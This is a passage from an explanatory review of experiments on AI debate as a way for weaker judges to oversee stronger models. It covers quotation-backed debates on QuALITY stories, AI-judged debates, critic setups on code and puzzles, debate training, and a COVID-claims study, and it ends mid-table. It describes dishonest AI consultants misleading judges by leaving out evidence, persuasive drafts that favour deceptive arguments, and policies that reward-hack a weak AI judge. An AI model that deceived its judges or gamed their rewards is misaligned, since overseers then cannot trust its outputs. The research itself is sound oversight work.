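Khan and colleagues recruited 30 fluent English speakers through Pareto, a company that supplies workers for such tasks, and paid them $35 an hour. The workers first practised on 24 easier questions about magazine articles and saw the right answer after each. They then judged 24 hard questions about stories without learning how they had done.

The researchers kept 21 of the original 30 workers. They removed those who often disagreed with the others or wrote poor explanations of their verdicts, without using an answer key. A later check showed that ranking workers by agreement gave nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy, so the remaining judges were probably more accurate than the full group.

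The test had 47 questions, each about a different story, and the judges had four weeks to answer them. There were four formats. In static debate, judges read a finished transcript. In interactive debate, they could comment or ask questions between rounds. Consultancy also had static and interactive versions, but in the static one GPT-4 Turbo had already questioned the consultant. The software generated a new transcript for every judgement, so two judges with the same question and format read different arguments. The researchers collected 953 judgements, or about 240 per format.

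### How much the debates helped

Debate's advantage over consultancy was statistically significant in both the static (p = 0.001) and interactive (p = 0.048) versions. It was about ten percentage points overall, as in Michael and colleagues' study. This agreement is encouraging because the two studies had different debaters, judges and stopping rules.

Judges' accuracy in consultancy is 78% in the paper, which matches its statement that they were wrong in 22% of consultancies, but 76% in the researchers' forum summary. The p-values suggest that the summary may give the result for static consultancy and the paper the result for static and interactive consultancy combined. Judges did equally well in static and interactive debate, so the weaker p-value for the interactive comparison implies that they did better in interactive consultancy than in static. With about 240 judgements per format and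 an ordinary test of two proportions, the p-values fit accuracies of roughly 77% for static consultancy and 81% for interactive.

The tests may also overstate how certain the difference is. Each question received between four and eight judgements in each format, and judgements of the same question are likely to be right or wrong together. If the tests treated all of them as independent, correcting for this could easily make the interactive result, which is only just significant, no longer significant. The static result is further from the threshold. Khan and colleagues also ran seven smaller experiments while developing their method, with different models, instructions and word limits. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy in every experiment that included both, and their accuracy in static debate stayed between 86% and 92%.

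The 60% figure for unaided judges comes from a separate experiment with 24 questions. Those questions may have been somewhat easier or harder to guess than the 47 in the main test, but that difference is unlikely to explain much of a 28-point gain.

Khan and colleagues did not measure how well their judges would have done with the whole story. In the earlier QuALITY study, readers with unlimited time answered 89% of the hard questions correctly. If 89% is the ceiling, debate closed 97% of the gap between unaided judges and fully informed ones. But Khan and colleagues used only questions that every unhurried reader had answered correctly, so they expect the true ceiling to be higher. If the ceiling is 100%, debate closed 70% of the gap.

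These figures don't separate the effect of quotations from that of argument, because debaters and consultants could both argue and quote in every format. In a survey during the development phase, 13 of the 16 judges who replied said they relied mostly on quotations to decide. This is only self-reported, but it makes it likely that checked evidence accounted for a good part of the gain.

### Questions from judges added nothing

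Judges were equally accurate in static and interactive debates. Khan and colleagues found this surprising, because a judge who can ask questions can direct the debaters to what is still unclear. The result contrasts with Michael and colleagues' pilots, where debates went badly when judges could not interrupt.

The debates differed in ways that could explain this. Khan and colleagues told their debaters to explain the story first and then attack the opponent's case, which may have answered many questions before a judge could ask them. They also fixed the number of rounds, so an interactive judge could not extend an unclear debate. In the survey, 44% of the judges who replied said more than three rounds would be useful. With about 240 judgements per format, the experiment could also have missed a benefit of around five points.

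As a result, one finished transcript can go to many judges. Khan and colleagues combined several verdicts on each question, giving more weight to confident ones. With six verdicts, accuracy in static debate reached 98%. Each judge had read a different transcript, so it is unclear whether pooling corrected judges' mistakes or made up for debates in which the correct side had argued badly.

### Judges who were too cautious

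Judges reported their confidence in steps of 5%, up to 95%, and could not choose 50%. During training the researchers showed them a score designed to reward honest estimates, but many judges concluded that the best strategy was always to claim maximum confidence. The researchers dropped the score and had the judges practise with an online calibration game instead.

In the main test, judges were better calibrated in debates than in consultancies, and in debates they tended to be underconfident. Judges were at least 75% confident in 65% of static debate verdicts, and 94% of these were right. Since overall accuracy was 88%, the less confident verdicts must have been right about 77% of the time. Low confidence was therefore a useful warning of error, but these verdicts were still much better than guesses.

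Michael and colleagues' judges, by contrast, were overconfident. Calibration practice may have helped Khan and colleagues' judges, and the 95% limit kept them from reporting the most extreme confidence levels.

### Poor quotations from the correct side

Khan and colleagues read the transcripts for all 161 wrong verdicts and recorded what contributed to each. A verdict could have several causes. The percentages below are consistent with a split of 57 debates and 104 consultancies.

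| Cause of the wrong verdict | Consultancies | Debates |
|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 74% | – |
| Correct side chose poor quotations | 13% | 67% |
| Correct side did not answer the opponent adequately | – | 26% |
| True answer was hard to show with quotations | 5% | 26% |
| Judge misread the exchange or missed key evidence | 11% | 25% |
| True answer was only implied by the story | 4% | 14% |
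| Judge believed a dishonest consultant who had no plausible evidence | 14% | – |

The debater arguing for the correct answer often failed to quote a line from the story that would have settled the question. Debaters also repeated quotations from earlier rounds instead of adding new ones. Michael and colleagues had found the same main weakness in human debaters, though less often. Khan and colleagues conclude that the debaters limited accuracy more than the judges did, and better debaters could presumably fix many of these errors.

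In one failed debate, the question was what a man called Paul is doing in Tangier. Paul and the narrator are both visitors from other planets. The narrator asks what Paul is doing on Earth, and Paul says he is doing research for a meat trust, since his people eat humanoid flesh. The narrator then says that he himself is looking for places to bring thrill-seeking tourists. The true answer is that Paul wants a source of protein, and the false answer is that he is scouting for tourists.

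The correct-side debater quoted the line about meat in all three rounds. The incorrect-side debater quoted the line about tourists and claimed that Paul had said it. Both quotations were genuine, but neither identified the speaker. The judge complained that there was no evidence such as "said Paul", then gave the false answer a 55% probability. This was partly because the software had highlighted the tourist passage as a real quotation, although that didn't show who was speaking. The next line begins "Paul frowned", and in it he worries about spoiling good meat. If the correct-side debater had quoted that line, the judge would probably have known which man was Paul.

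Dishonest consultants could succeed just by leaving passages out. In one consultancy, the question was why nobody in a small town has heard of a man called Haron Gorka. The true answer is that he comes from another star system, but the consultant argued that he uses a false name. The consultant quoted a post office worker and the police, who did not know the name, but left out a line about visiting "every habitable star system from our home near Canopus". The judge suggested that Gorka might be an alien, and later that he might be a recluse living under his real name. The consultant kept pointing out that the townspeople had not heard of him, and the judge gave the false answer a probability of 55%.

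### The effect of more persuasive debaters

The paper's title, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, refers mainly to experiments with AI judges. Khan and colleagues entered 20 versions of four language models in a tournament. Some versions used best-of-N selection from up to 32 drafts, and others revised their arguments after criticism from another copy of the model. Each pair debated 291 questions twice, swapping sides so that neither gained from having the easier answers.

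The researchers measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If two debaters have ratings $E_1$ and $E_2$, the first should win with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_2 - E_1)/400}}.$$

GPT-4 Turbo had a rating of 141 when it used the best of 16 drafts. Anthropic's Claude 2.1 had a rating of 79 with the best of four drafts, so GPT-4 Turbo should beat it 59% of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a rating of −60 with the best of 16, so GPT-4 Turbo should beat it 76% of the time.

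Calculating a rating requires only the judges' verdicts, not the right answers. Khan and colleagues then used the right answers to check which side had gained, and found that debaters were more persuasive when they defended true answers. This advantage was larger for stronger debaters. When two copies of the same model debated 400 other questions, the AI judge was also more accurate if the model was stronger. For these questions, refuting a lie was easier than telling one, as Irving and colleagues had hoped.

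In consultancy, by contrast, the AI judge's accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive, because persuasion helped dishonest consultants more than honest ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that RLHF had already made the models good at defending true answers and bad at defending false ones, and that choosing among many drafts then gave dishonest consultants a chance to find deceptive arguments they would not have produced at the first attempt.

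Quotation probably accounts for part of the improvement in debate. The better debaters used more and longer verified quotes, and GPT-4 Turbo invented fewer quotations than the other models. Best-of-N selection encourages verified quoting because the copy of the model that rates the drafts has instructions not to trust unverified passages. But better quoting cannot explain all of the improvement, since consultants could quote too and judges' accuracy with them still fell. The results suggest that persuasive skill helps judges when an opponent has it too and both sides can show reliable evidence. The tournament did not test whether this holds when debaters have no source to quote.

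Khan and colleagues ran a smaller test with human judges, who read debates by the weaker versions of Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The judges gave 519 judgements on 32 questions, including some on consultancies, and were significantly less accurate than with GPT-4 Turbo's debates. The two weaker models gave very similar results with human judges, although their Elo ratings were 139 points apart. Khan and colleagues infer that different things persuade people and AI judges. A result with one kind of judge may therefore not hold for the other.

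### Quotations alone, arguments alone, and both

Khan and colleagues tested the three kinds of evidence by changing what the debaters could write. The debaters could only quote the story in one version, only argue in another, and do both in the third, as in the main experiment. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the debates, with best-of-16 selection, and also judged them. No human judged any of these versions.

The AI judge was most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with quotations and arguments, and least accurate with arguments alone. The order was the same in consultancy, and Khan and colleagues describe accuracy with quotations alone as much higher than accuracy with both.

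Accuracy was probably lowest without quotations because debaters could then invent facts about the story. More surprisingly, adding arguments to quotations made the judge less accurate. Khan and colleagues suggest this is because letting debaters use any words of their own helps the side defending the false answer. A real passage may not support that answer well, but a debater who can also write arguments can misdescribe the passage, attribute it to the wrong character, or explain away the opponent's evidence.

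In the Tangier debate, for example, quote-only rules would still have let the incorrect-side debater show the line about tourists, but not claim that Paul said it. The correct-side debater could not have denied that he did. The judge would have seen two lines without being told who spoke them, and the correct side could still have resolved the doubt by quoting the line in which Paul frowns. No passage in the story would settle it for the incorrect side.

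In the earlier worked example, most of the gain from debate came from replies that exposed misleading quotations, and free argument makes such replies easier to write. But the AI judge's results suggest that, in these debates, free argument gave the incorrect side more opportunities to mislead than it gave the correct side to explain. The comparison is not evidence against replies themselves, because a debater can sometimes answer a misleading quotation just by quoting a better passage.

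The amount of quotation may also have mattered. If the word limits stayed the same, a debater who wrote no arguments could fill all 150 words with passages from the story. The judge would then have read more of the story, and some of the improvement would come from the extra text rather than the lack of argument. A fairer comparison would show the judge the same quotations with and without the debaters' arguments, as Parrish and colleagues did.

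The choice of questions also favoured quotations. Every unhurried reader had agreed on the answer, so the story usually contained good evidence for it. Quotations without explanation would probably help less where the answer is only implied or depends on many scattered hints. Such questions were hard for debaters even when they could argue in prose. In 26% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the true answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations.

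Despite the result, Khan and colleagues kept arguments in the main experiment because they considered the combination of arguments and quotations more natural for human readers and closer to the way people use language models. This is a reasonable choice for a study of realistic debates, but it means their human judges never saw the format that worked best for their AI judge.

### Would human judges show the same order?

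AI judges have weaknesses that could make free argument especially likely to mislead them. GPT-4 Turbo favoured longer arguments even when they were worse, so the researchers imposed strict word limits. It did not at first distrust unverified quotations, and it was overconfident, whereas human judges of debates were underconfident.

Khan and colleagues examined that last problem by altering the labels on one side's quotations in debates on 150 questions. With the original instructions, relabelling verified quotations as unverified barely changed the judge's accuracy. The researchers then explained the labels more fully and told the judge to consider them before deciding. Accuracy was now high when the incorrect side's quotations were labelled unverified and low when the correct side's were. The judge had learnt to use the labels, but the earlier result shows that a quotation check does little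 if the judge does not understand what it means.

Human judges also did better than GPT-4 Turbo when debates contained both quotations and arguments. They were right 88% of the time and the AI judge 76%, so people had less to gain from the removal of misleading prose. They might also find isolated passages harder to understand without having read the story, because they need to know who the characters are and when each event happens. GPT-4 Turbo may have had an advantage if these old stories, which are freely available online, were in its training data. It did no better than chance (48%) when it saw only the questions, but a long quotation might have helped it recall the story.

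The little human evidence available, however, weakly agrees with the AI judge's results. Parrish and colleagues' judges were, if anything, slightly less accurate when they saw arguments as well as excerpts, but when an excerpt came without an explanation, they could open the story to make sense of it. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of Khan and colleagues' three-way comparison with human judges or newer models, so the ranking of the three formats for people who cannot read the source remains unknown.

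### A dispute over how far the results extend

Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates in which the judge receives verified evidence, and they expect useful forms of debate to depend on such evidence. They suggest that in other fields it might come from experimental data or computer simulations. They leave open whether debate would work when the evidence is a large scientific literature rather than a story of about 8,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). A model may also have learned a fact in training without being able to cite a source, and a quotation check cannot verify that fact.

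When the researchers announced the paper online, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that the abstract overstated the results. In it, the researchers claimed that debate consistently helps people and models answer questions, but didn't mention that the finding came from one dataset where the debaters had extra information. Greenblatt also understood that debate had failed on other kinds of task. He thought readers should know that the researchers had found a case where debate worked well, rather than picking an interesting task and then seeing debate succeed on it.

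Valentine, one of the paper's co-authors, largely agreed and promised to change the abstract. The version later published at a machine learning conference names QuALITY in the sentence about debate's benefits and describes the judges as lacking information but otherwise as capable as the debaters.

The failures Greenblatt had in mind are in the paper's appendix. Khan and colleagues had first tried debate on ten sets of questions with no hidden text, using GPT-4 as both debater and judge. Accuracy was lower than when they asked the model directly, except on a set of questions about common misconceptions. GPT-4's debates did not help a weaker judge, Claude 2, either. The researchers think that a judge who can already answer a question may ignore the debate or be confused by it, and that the debaters sometimes knew too little to argue well.

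Valentine did not consider these failures strong evidence against debate, because the team had spent only a few weeks on them and had not trained any debaters. But he pointed out that the link between more persuasive debaters and more accurate judges had been tested only on QuALITY. He thought stronger debaters should next face a weaker judge with no hidden text, and he would count it against debate if the judge's answers did not improve. *When does debate help a weak judge?* later tested debate on code and logic, but its debaters did not have directly opposed goals, so it cannot show whether Khan and colleagues' adversarial format would succeed there.

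## Debates judged by AI models, with and without a source text

Khan and colleagues' brief trials without a hidden text did not settle whether debate can help a judge who already sees everything the debaters see. Kenton and colleagues studied this question on a much larger scale. They used the same debate procedure on tasks with a hidden text and verified quotes and on tasks with neither. To save money and time, they used AI models as judges instead of humans.

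### One procedure and nine sets of questions

Kenton and colleagues took 128 questions from each of nine collections and gave each question one right and one wrong answer. Only the debaters could read the source text for three of the collections: QuALITY, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles), and a version of GPQA (very hard science questions). The source text for GPQA was an expert's explanation of the right answer, which the debaters could quote.

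Five collections had no source text: the original version of GPQA, MMLU (school and college subjects), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), GSM8K (school mathematics) and PrOntoQA (formal logic). The ninth collection, MMMU, had college-level questions with images that the judge could also see.

Two copies of Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 debated for three rounds, with up to 150 words a turn. For each turn, the model wrote four drafts and picked the most persuasive. The judges were Gemma 7B (the weakest), GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. Each judge also answered the questions unaided and after questioning a consultant.

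Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task, but the consultants defended a false answer half the time. The unaided baseline is a harder test:

| Judge | Debate against unaided answers, hidden text | Debate against unaided answers, no source |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
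| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues consider the two middle judges the most informative. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate, and on the tasks without a source Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging debaters no more capable than itself. The two middle judges produced one small gain, for GPT-3.5, and one unclear result. The gain is only just significant, and with four judges tested, one such result could easily arise by chance. Debate made no significant difference on the questions with images, which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge.

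Judges did about as well after one round as after three, so the debaters' replies to each other did not measurably help. Asking judges to reason step by step before answering either made no difference or lowered their accuracy. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a weak judge that works through the problem alone may disregard better reasoning from the debaters.

### Information or quotation?

These results seem to favour quote-backed debate over free-form debate, but the comparison is confounded by differences in what the judge can see. When the text is hidden, a judge without help knows none of it, so almost anything that passes on part of the text will raise accuracy. The gain may therefore come from receiving any information about the text rather than from the quoting rule. On the tasks without a source, the judge has the same material as the debaters, who can help only by pointing out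 something the judge has missed or could not work out.

Suppose a judge scores 50% unaided on questions about Ines's story and 80% after a quote-backed debate. If the same judge would score 75% after reading a few passages picked by a neutral search program, the debate itself added only five points. In the study by Perez and colleagues, readers got most of their improvement from such a program, although the passages in that study were short.

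Two of Kenton and colleagues' findings fit this explanation. Every judge was most accurate when it could read the whole source instead of a debate about it. Stronger debaters also made verdicts more accurate on the hidden-text tasks but made little difference on the others. Kenton and colleagues suggest that judges depend more on debaters when they have no other way to get the information.

The two versions of GPQA come closest to a fair comparison because they use the same questions. But in the hidden-text version, the debaters can read and quote an expert's explanation, so they know more about the answer than they otherwise would. To isolate the effect of the quoting rule, researchers would need to test debates with and without checked quotations, both when the judge can read the source and when the judge cannot. Khan and colleagues tested half of this design and found that, with the story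 hidden, their AI judge did better with quotations and arguments than with arguments alone. The quoting rule therefore probably helps a judge who cannot read the source. But Kenton and colleagues doubt that people who supervise very capable AI systems will have such a convenient way to check what those systems tell them.

A quoting rule would have prevented few of the errors on tasks without a source text. Kenton and colleagues read 24 such debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly, 12 about formal logic and 12 about common misconceptions. In 11 of the logic debates, the judge made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's case. Six of the errors about misconceptions came from ambiguous questions. Only one of the 24 debates required verified outside information to judge. Debates about news or medical research would probably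 require it far more often.

### When the expert chooses the answer

Kenton and colleagues also studied what happens when the expert chooses which answer to defend. The expert, Gemini Pro 1.5, chose correctly on 88% of the hidden-text questions, 84% of those without a source and 71% of those with images. A judge who always accepted its choice would therefore be right on 88% of the hidden-text questions, compared with 50% in ordinary consultancy.

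Debate no longer gave judges higher overall accuracy than this more realistic form of consultancy. Judges did better with the consultant on hidden-text tasks. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well in both formats, and the weaker judges did better with the consultant.

Judges made different mistakes in the two formats, though. They accepted a consultant's answer about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent challenged the answer, they rejected slightly more right answers but far more wrong ones. If developers train a system on these verdicts, they will reinforce the mistakes that judges accept.

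### A critic for programs and puzzles

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debates in which the judge saw the whole problem and no model was made to defend a false answer. One AI model, the proposer, wrote a solution. Another, the critic, said whether it agreed and argued for its view. The judge then decided whether the solution was correct. For comparison, other judges saw only the proposer's solution and its defence. None of the models had been trained for debate.

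Elasky and colleagues used 976 programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, because a computer can check the solutions. They measured the judge's performance with macro-F1. For each verdict, "correct" and "incorrect", this combines precision $P$, the share of such verdicts that are right, and recall $R$, the share of such cases that the judge finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

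Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts every solution has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of 41%, because it never identifies an incorrect solution.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points |
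| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programs | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 points (not significant) |

With simpler instructions, the gain for the larger Qwen pair was 7.3 points. In the three pairs that improved, the share of incorrect solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected correct solutions about as often as before.

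The critics gave the judges something specific to check, such as an input on which a program would fail. A failing input can serve the same purpose as a verified quote because the judge can test it without trusting the critic, but the judge has to do the checking, whereas software checks a quotation. In the two pairs that did not improve, judges checked the solution much less often once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise the criticism instead. The critics in those pairs were also no better than the judges at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

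Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is the better evaluator and the judge checks the critic's claims. With only five pairs, they cannot separate these two conditions from the models' general ability. Removing all replies made no measurable difference, so a single independent criticism provided nearly all the benefit. Their later account, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, adds a test on mathematics and reports gains only when the judge is above a certain level of capability.

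### Training debaters who can quote

The 2018 proposal was to train AI systems through debate, not just to have already trained systems argue. But debaters trained this way can learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses instead of making better arguments, which is called reward hacking.

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes an early debate experiment at the AI company Anthropic. Versions of the company's Claude 2 model argued about QuALITY stories that the judge could not see, and software labelled their quotations as verified or unverified. Each debater made one statement without seeing the other's, because earlier models had failed to engage with their opponents over several rounds. The winning statement received a reward equal to the judge's margin of preference, and the losing statement received an equal penalty.

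The judge was another version of Claude 2. Radhakrishnan trained it alongside the debaters by showing it the right answers to 1,586 questions, then tested it on 500 others.

| Stage of training | Judge who read the debate | Judge who saw only the question and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| Step 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| Step 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

Debate's advantage over the unaided baseline grew from about 6 points to 11. These figures average over weaker and stronger debaters at every stage, so the improvement comes from training the judge. Radhakrishnan found no strong link between the debaters' skill and the judge's accuracy, even though training made the debaters more persuasive. The amount the debaters quoted stayed roughly constant.

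A year later, Arnesen, Rein and Michael did find such a link. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, they trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to debate QuALITY stories over two rounds. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that they had trained on human verdicts and then left unchanged.

At each turn, the debater wrote two alternative speeches, and the researchers continued the debate from each one. A speech's reward $r$ was the judge's average confidence in that debater at the end. Training then pushed the model towards preferring the first speech with probability

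$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-7(r_1 - r_2)}}.$$

If one speech leaves the judge 70% confident and the other 50%, the target is a preference of about 80% for the first. This process relies only on the judge's opinion and doesn't use the correct answer.

After training, the debater beat its starting version in 82.5% of debates, and judges of its debates were four percentage points more accurate, or about 17 more correct verdicts on the 433 test questions. Consultants trained in a similar way also became more convincing, but their training did not make the judge more accurate.

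Arnesen and colleagues used the same judge to find out what an opponent contributes. Averaged over all stages of training, its accuracy was as follows:

| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged together | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Judges were nine points more accurate with debate than with one consultant, and seven of those points came from having a case for each answer and being able to compare them. At most two points came from debaters answering each other, and part of that difference may be due to how the researchers had trained them. Single-round debates, in which debaters could not reply, produced equally accurate verdicts. The correct side's ability to expose a misleading quotation, which mattered so much in the earlier worked example, therefore contributed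 little here, perhaps because a small model was bad at it.

After training, the debater quoted 96% more words than before, while the consultant quoted 70% fewer, although that drop was barely significant. The consultant's second speech repeated almost all the quotations from its first. Debate therefore rewarded showing evidence, and consultancy did not. But the confound with hidden texts applies here too, because more quotation also showed the judge more of the story.

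### Training a solver and a critic on mathematics

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained debaters without any source text. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge replaces the human raters of RLHF. One copy of a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, called Alice, solves a mathematics problem. Another copy, called Bob, critiques the solution in at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the experiment. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then decides whether Alice's final answer is right.

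The researchers asked the judge for eight verdicts on each debate. If six favoured Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. They compared training through debate with training Alice alone before the same judge, and with training her on the known right answers, which gives an approximate upper limit. When training through debate or with Alice alone before the judge, they used the right answers only to measure progress.

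| How Alice was trained | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads only Alice's solution | 72.6% |
| Judge also reads Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Reward for the right answer | 77.3% |

These percentages measure how often Alice solved the problem, not how often the judge was right. Debate closed 45% of the gap between the other two methods. The two-point gain is small, and its calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which makes the gain look more certain than it is.

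The larger difference appeared later in training. Without Bob, Alice's rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell, and the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy stayed near its best. Developers without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training, so they need that stability. However, debate training used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems, so slower learning may explain part of the delay in reward hacking.

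The researchers made the judge very weak by stopping it from reasoning privately and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Critiques helped this judge stay reliable, and letting Alice answer Bob helped further. Her reply made no difference with the ordinary judge.

Even a critic who knows the truth may struggle to convince the judge. In a separate experiment, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues used the right answers to train Bob. Bob learnt to tell Alice's correct solutions from her incorrect ones reasonably well, but improved only slowly when the reward depended on persuading the judge of the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too erratic to learn from, or too hard to change.

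The evidence on training without a source is mixed. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues report that Wells and others (2026) ran a similar experiment with a smaller model and easier problems, and found that accuracy rose while reward hacking got worse. Gould and others (2026) chose the best of several drafts as a substitute for training. They found that a critic improved accuracy, but that selecting more persuasive critiques added little.

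### A rule against unproved citations

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues restricted appeals to outside authority but did not check quotations. They told the judge to let Alice use standard definitions and well-known facts from an undergraduate mathematics degree without proof. If she relied on an advanced theorem, a published solution, a paper or a blog post, she had to prove the result in full, or the judge had to count her solution as incorrect. They also warned the judge that Alice might cite results that do not exist, and left the judge to decide which results were advanced.

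A quoting rule deals with the same danger by letting the judge rely on a source once software has confirmed that the quoted passage is genuine. The citation rule instead bars the judge from relying on the source at all, so citing a real theorem without proof counts against Alice just as citing an invented one does. The judge can therefore reject a solution whose final answer is right.

The citation rule suits mathematics because a debater can prove a result instead of relying on the authority of whoever published it. Nobody can prove from first principles why Ines sold her boat or how many patients recovered in a trial, so debaters have to show a record or ask the judge to trust them. Even in mathematics, the rule depends on a weak judge recognising an advanced result and checking its proof, whereas matching a quotation to the source text requires no judgement.

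The experiment does not show whether the rule helps. The rule applied whether or not Bob took part, so it cannot explain the difference between the two methods, and the researchers report no training without it.

### How well AI judges stand in for people

AI models were the judges in all these experiments, and human judges might have ranked the methods differently. In Khan and colleagues' study, human and AI judges both did better with debate than with consultancy, but the two groups of judges differed in accuracy and in which debaters persuaded them.

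Training an AI judge on human verdicts can make it judge more like a person. Before Arnesen and colleagues trained GPT-4 Turbo, it agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although the consultants were wrong in half the cases. After training on verdicts from experiments by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues, it was more accurate and better calibrated on transcripts it had not seen. The test used debates about QuALITY stories, so it does not show that the model would judge like a person on mathematics or science.

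Elasky and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Zheng and others in which strong AI judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time. But the judges also favoured longer answers, answers in certain positions and their own writing. A judge can also agree with people's preferences without finding the true answer, especially when the people may be misled. In 2026, researchers compared human and AI judges directly on debates about unfamiliar science.

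AI judges may also have weaknesses that people do not share. Kenton and colleagues suspect that ordinary training prepares models better for answering questions than for judging debates, which would make debate look less useful than it is. The judge and debaters in the mathematics experiment came from the same family of models and had similar training, so debates between people and much more capable systems could fail in other ways. However, if developers use older AI models to supervise the training of newer ones, results with AI judges will apply to that use more directly than results with people will.

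## Cited free-form debate on COVID-19 and climate claims

When a debate is about a public question rather than an obscure story, judges usually have an opinion beforehand, and debaters rarely have a single trusted text to quote. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate under these conditions in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. Judges with known opinions about the pandemic decided whether claims about COVID-19 were true. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, argued both sides in its own words and cited sources.

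Judges were right about 63.2% of the claims before the debates and 70.1% afterwards. With a single consultant, they went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

### Citations that judges could not check

At the start of a session, the judge read a claim, decided whether it was true or false, and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. In a debate, one copy of GPT-4o then argued that the claim was true and another that it was false, over three rounds (opening arguments, rebuttals and closing arguments). After each round the judge had to write at least 50 characters, which could be a question to either debater. In a consultancy, one copy argued for a randomly assigned answer. The judge then gave a final answer and confidence. Both kinds of session took about 11 minutes.

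The researchers gave GPT-4o a pool of sources to cite. For each claim, they collected the top 15 Google search results, took the short extracts from the results page, and had GPT-4o expand them to provide enough text. They deliberately included misinformation because the debater on the incorrect side would otherwise have had little to cite. Accurate sources were easy to find, but to find misleading ones the researchers often had to search unreliable websites or look far down the results.

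Judges saw neither the sources nor the pool, only what the debaters wrote about them. The procedure had nothing like the software that matched quotations in Khan and colleagues' experiments. Even a quotation that matched the pool might not have matched the original source, because GPT-4o had written much of the pool's text by expanding extracts of a sentence or two. Rahman and colleagues say they took care to keep the expanded versions faithful to the originals.

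The debates were therefore free-form, with citations. An opponent could object that a source was unreliable or had been misrepresented, but the judge then had to decide which AI system to believe.

Debaters mostly answered evidence with other evidence. When two AI models rated the transcripts for persuasive tactics, both found conflicting evidence in about two thirds of debates, but found debaters pointing out inconsistencies or fallacies in only 7% or 8%. Judges can often verify an inconsistency by rereading the debate, but they had no way to verify conflicting evidence.

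### One argument about winter viruses

One of the published transcripts concerns a claim that most viruses in a certain group are seasonal and peak in winter. The AI system arguing against the claim points to differences in host species and environmental conditions. It concludes that it is "inaccurate to claim that the majority have a winter seasonality", because the group is diverse and has significant exceptions.

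A judge can find the weakness in this argument without any source. Exceptions do not refute a claim about a majority. If six out of ten viruses peak in winter, the claim is true even though four do not. An opponent could point this out in one sentence, and the judge could see that the opponent was right.

The judge has to take everything else on trust, including whether seasonality varies with the host species, whether the cited sources say so, and how many of the viruses are exceptions. The number of exceptions would settle the matter, but if the judge asked for it, the debater could give any figure and the opponent could give another. A verified quote would at least show that somebody had published the figure.

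How much reasoning helps a judge depends on the claim. One claim in the study was that homemade cloth masks block bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks, and most people know enough about fabric to have a sensible view. Another was that talking produces thousands of droplets that can stay in the air for eight to 14 minutes, and a judge can't work out by reasoning whether those numbers are right.

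### Judges chosen for their beliefs

Rahman and colleagues recruited judges in the United States through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They surveyed 650 people about the origin of the virus, the safety and effectiveness of vaccines, and the usefulness of masks. From these they chose 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, defined as people who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks were ineffective.

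The claims came from Check-COVID, a collection of claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. GPT-4o selected claims that were plausible whether true or false, contained checkable facts, and might be judged differently depending on a person's beliefs about the pandemic. The researchers then reviewed these by hand, kept 121, and gave judges a balanced mix of true and false ones.

These beliefs had little effect on the judges' first answers. Before the debates, mainstream judges were right about 64.2% of claims and sceptics about 62.0%. Before the consultancies, the figures were 63.4% and 59.3%. The judges had strong opinions about the pandemic, but many of the claims probably did not bear on those opinions. Somebody who distrusts vaccines, for example, may have no firm view on whether men produce more antibodies than women.

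### Accuracy before and after

The last two columns of the table are counts worked out from the published percentages.

| Judges and format | Sessions | Right before | Right after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
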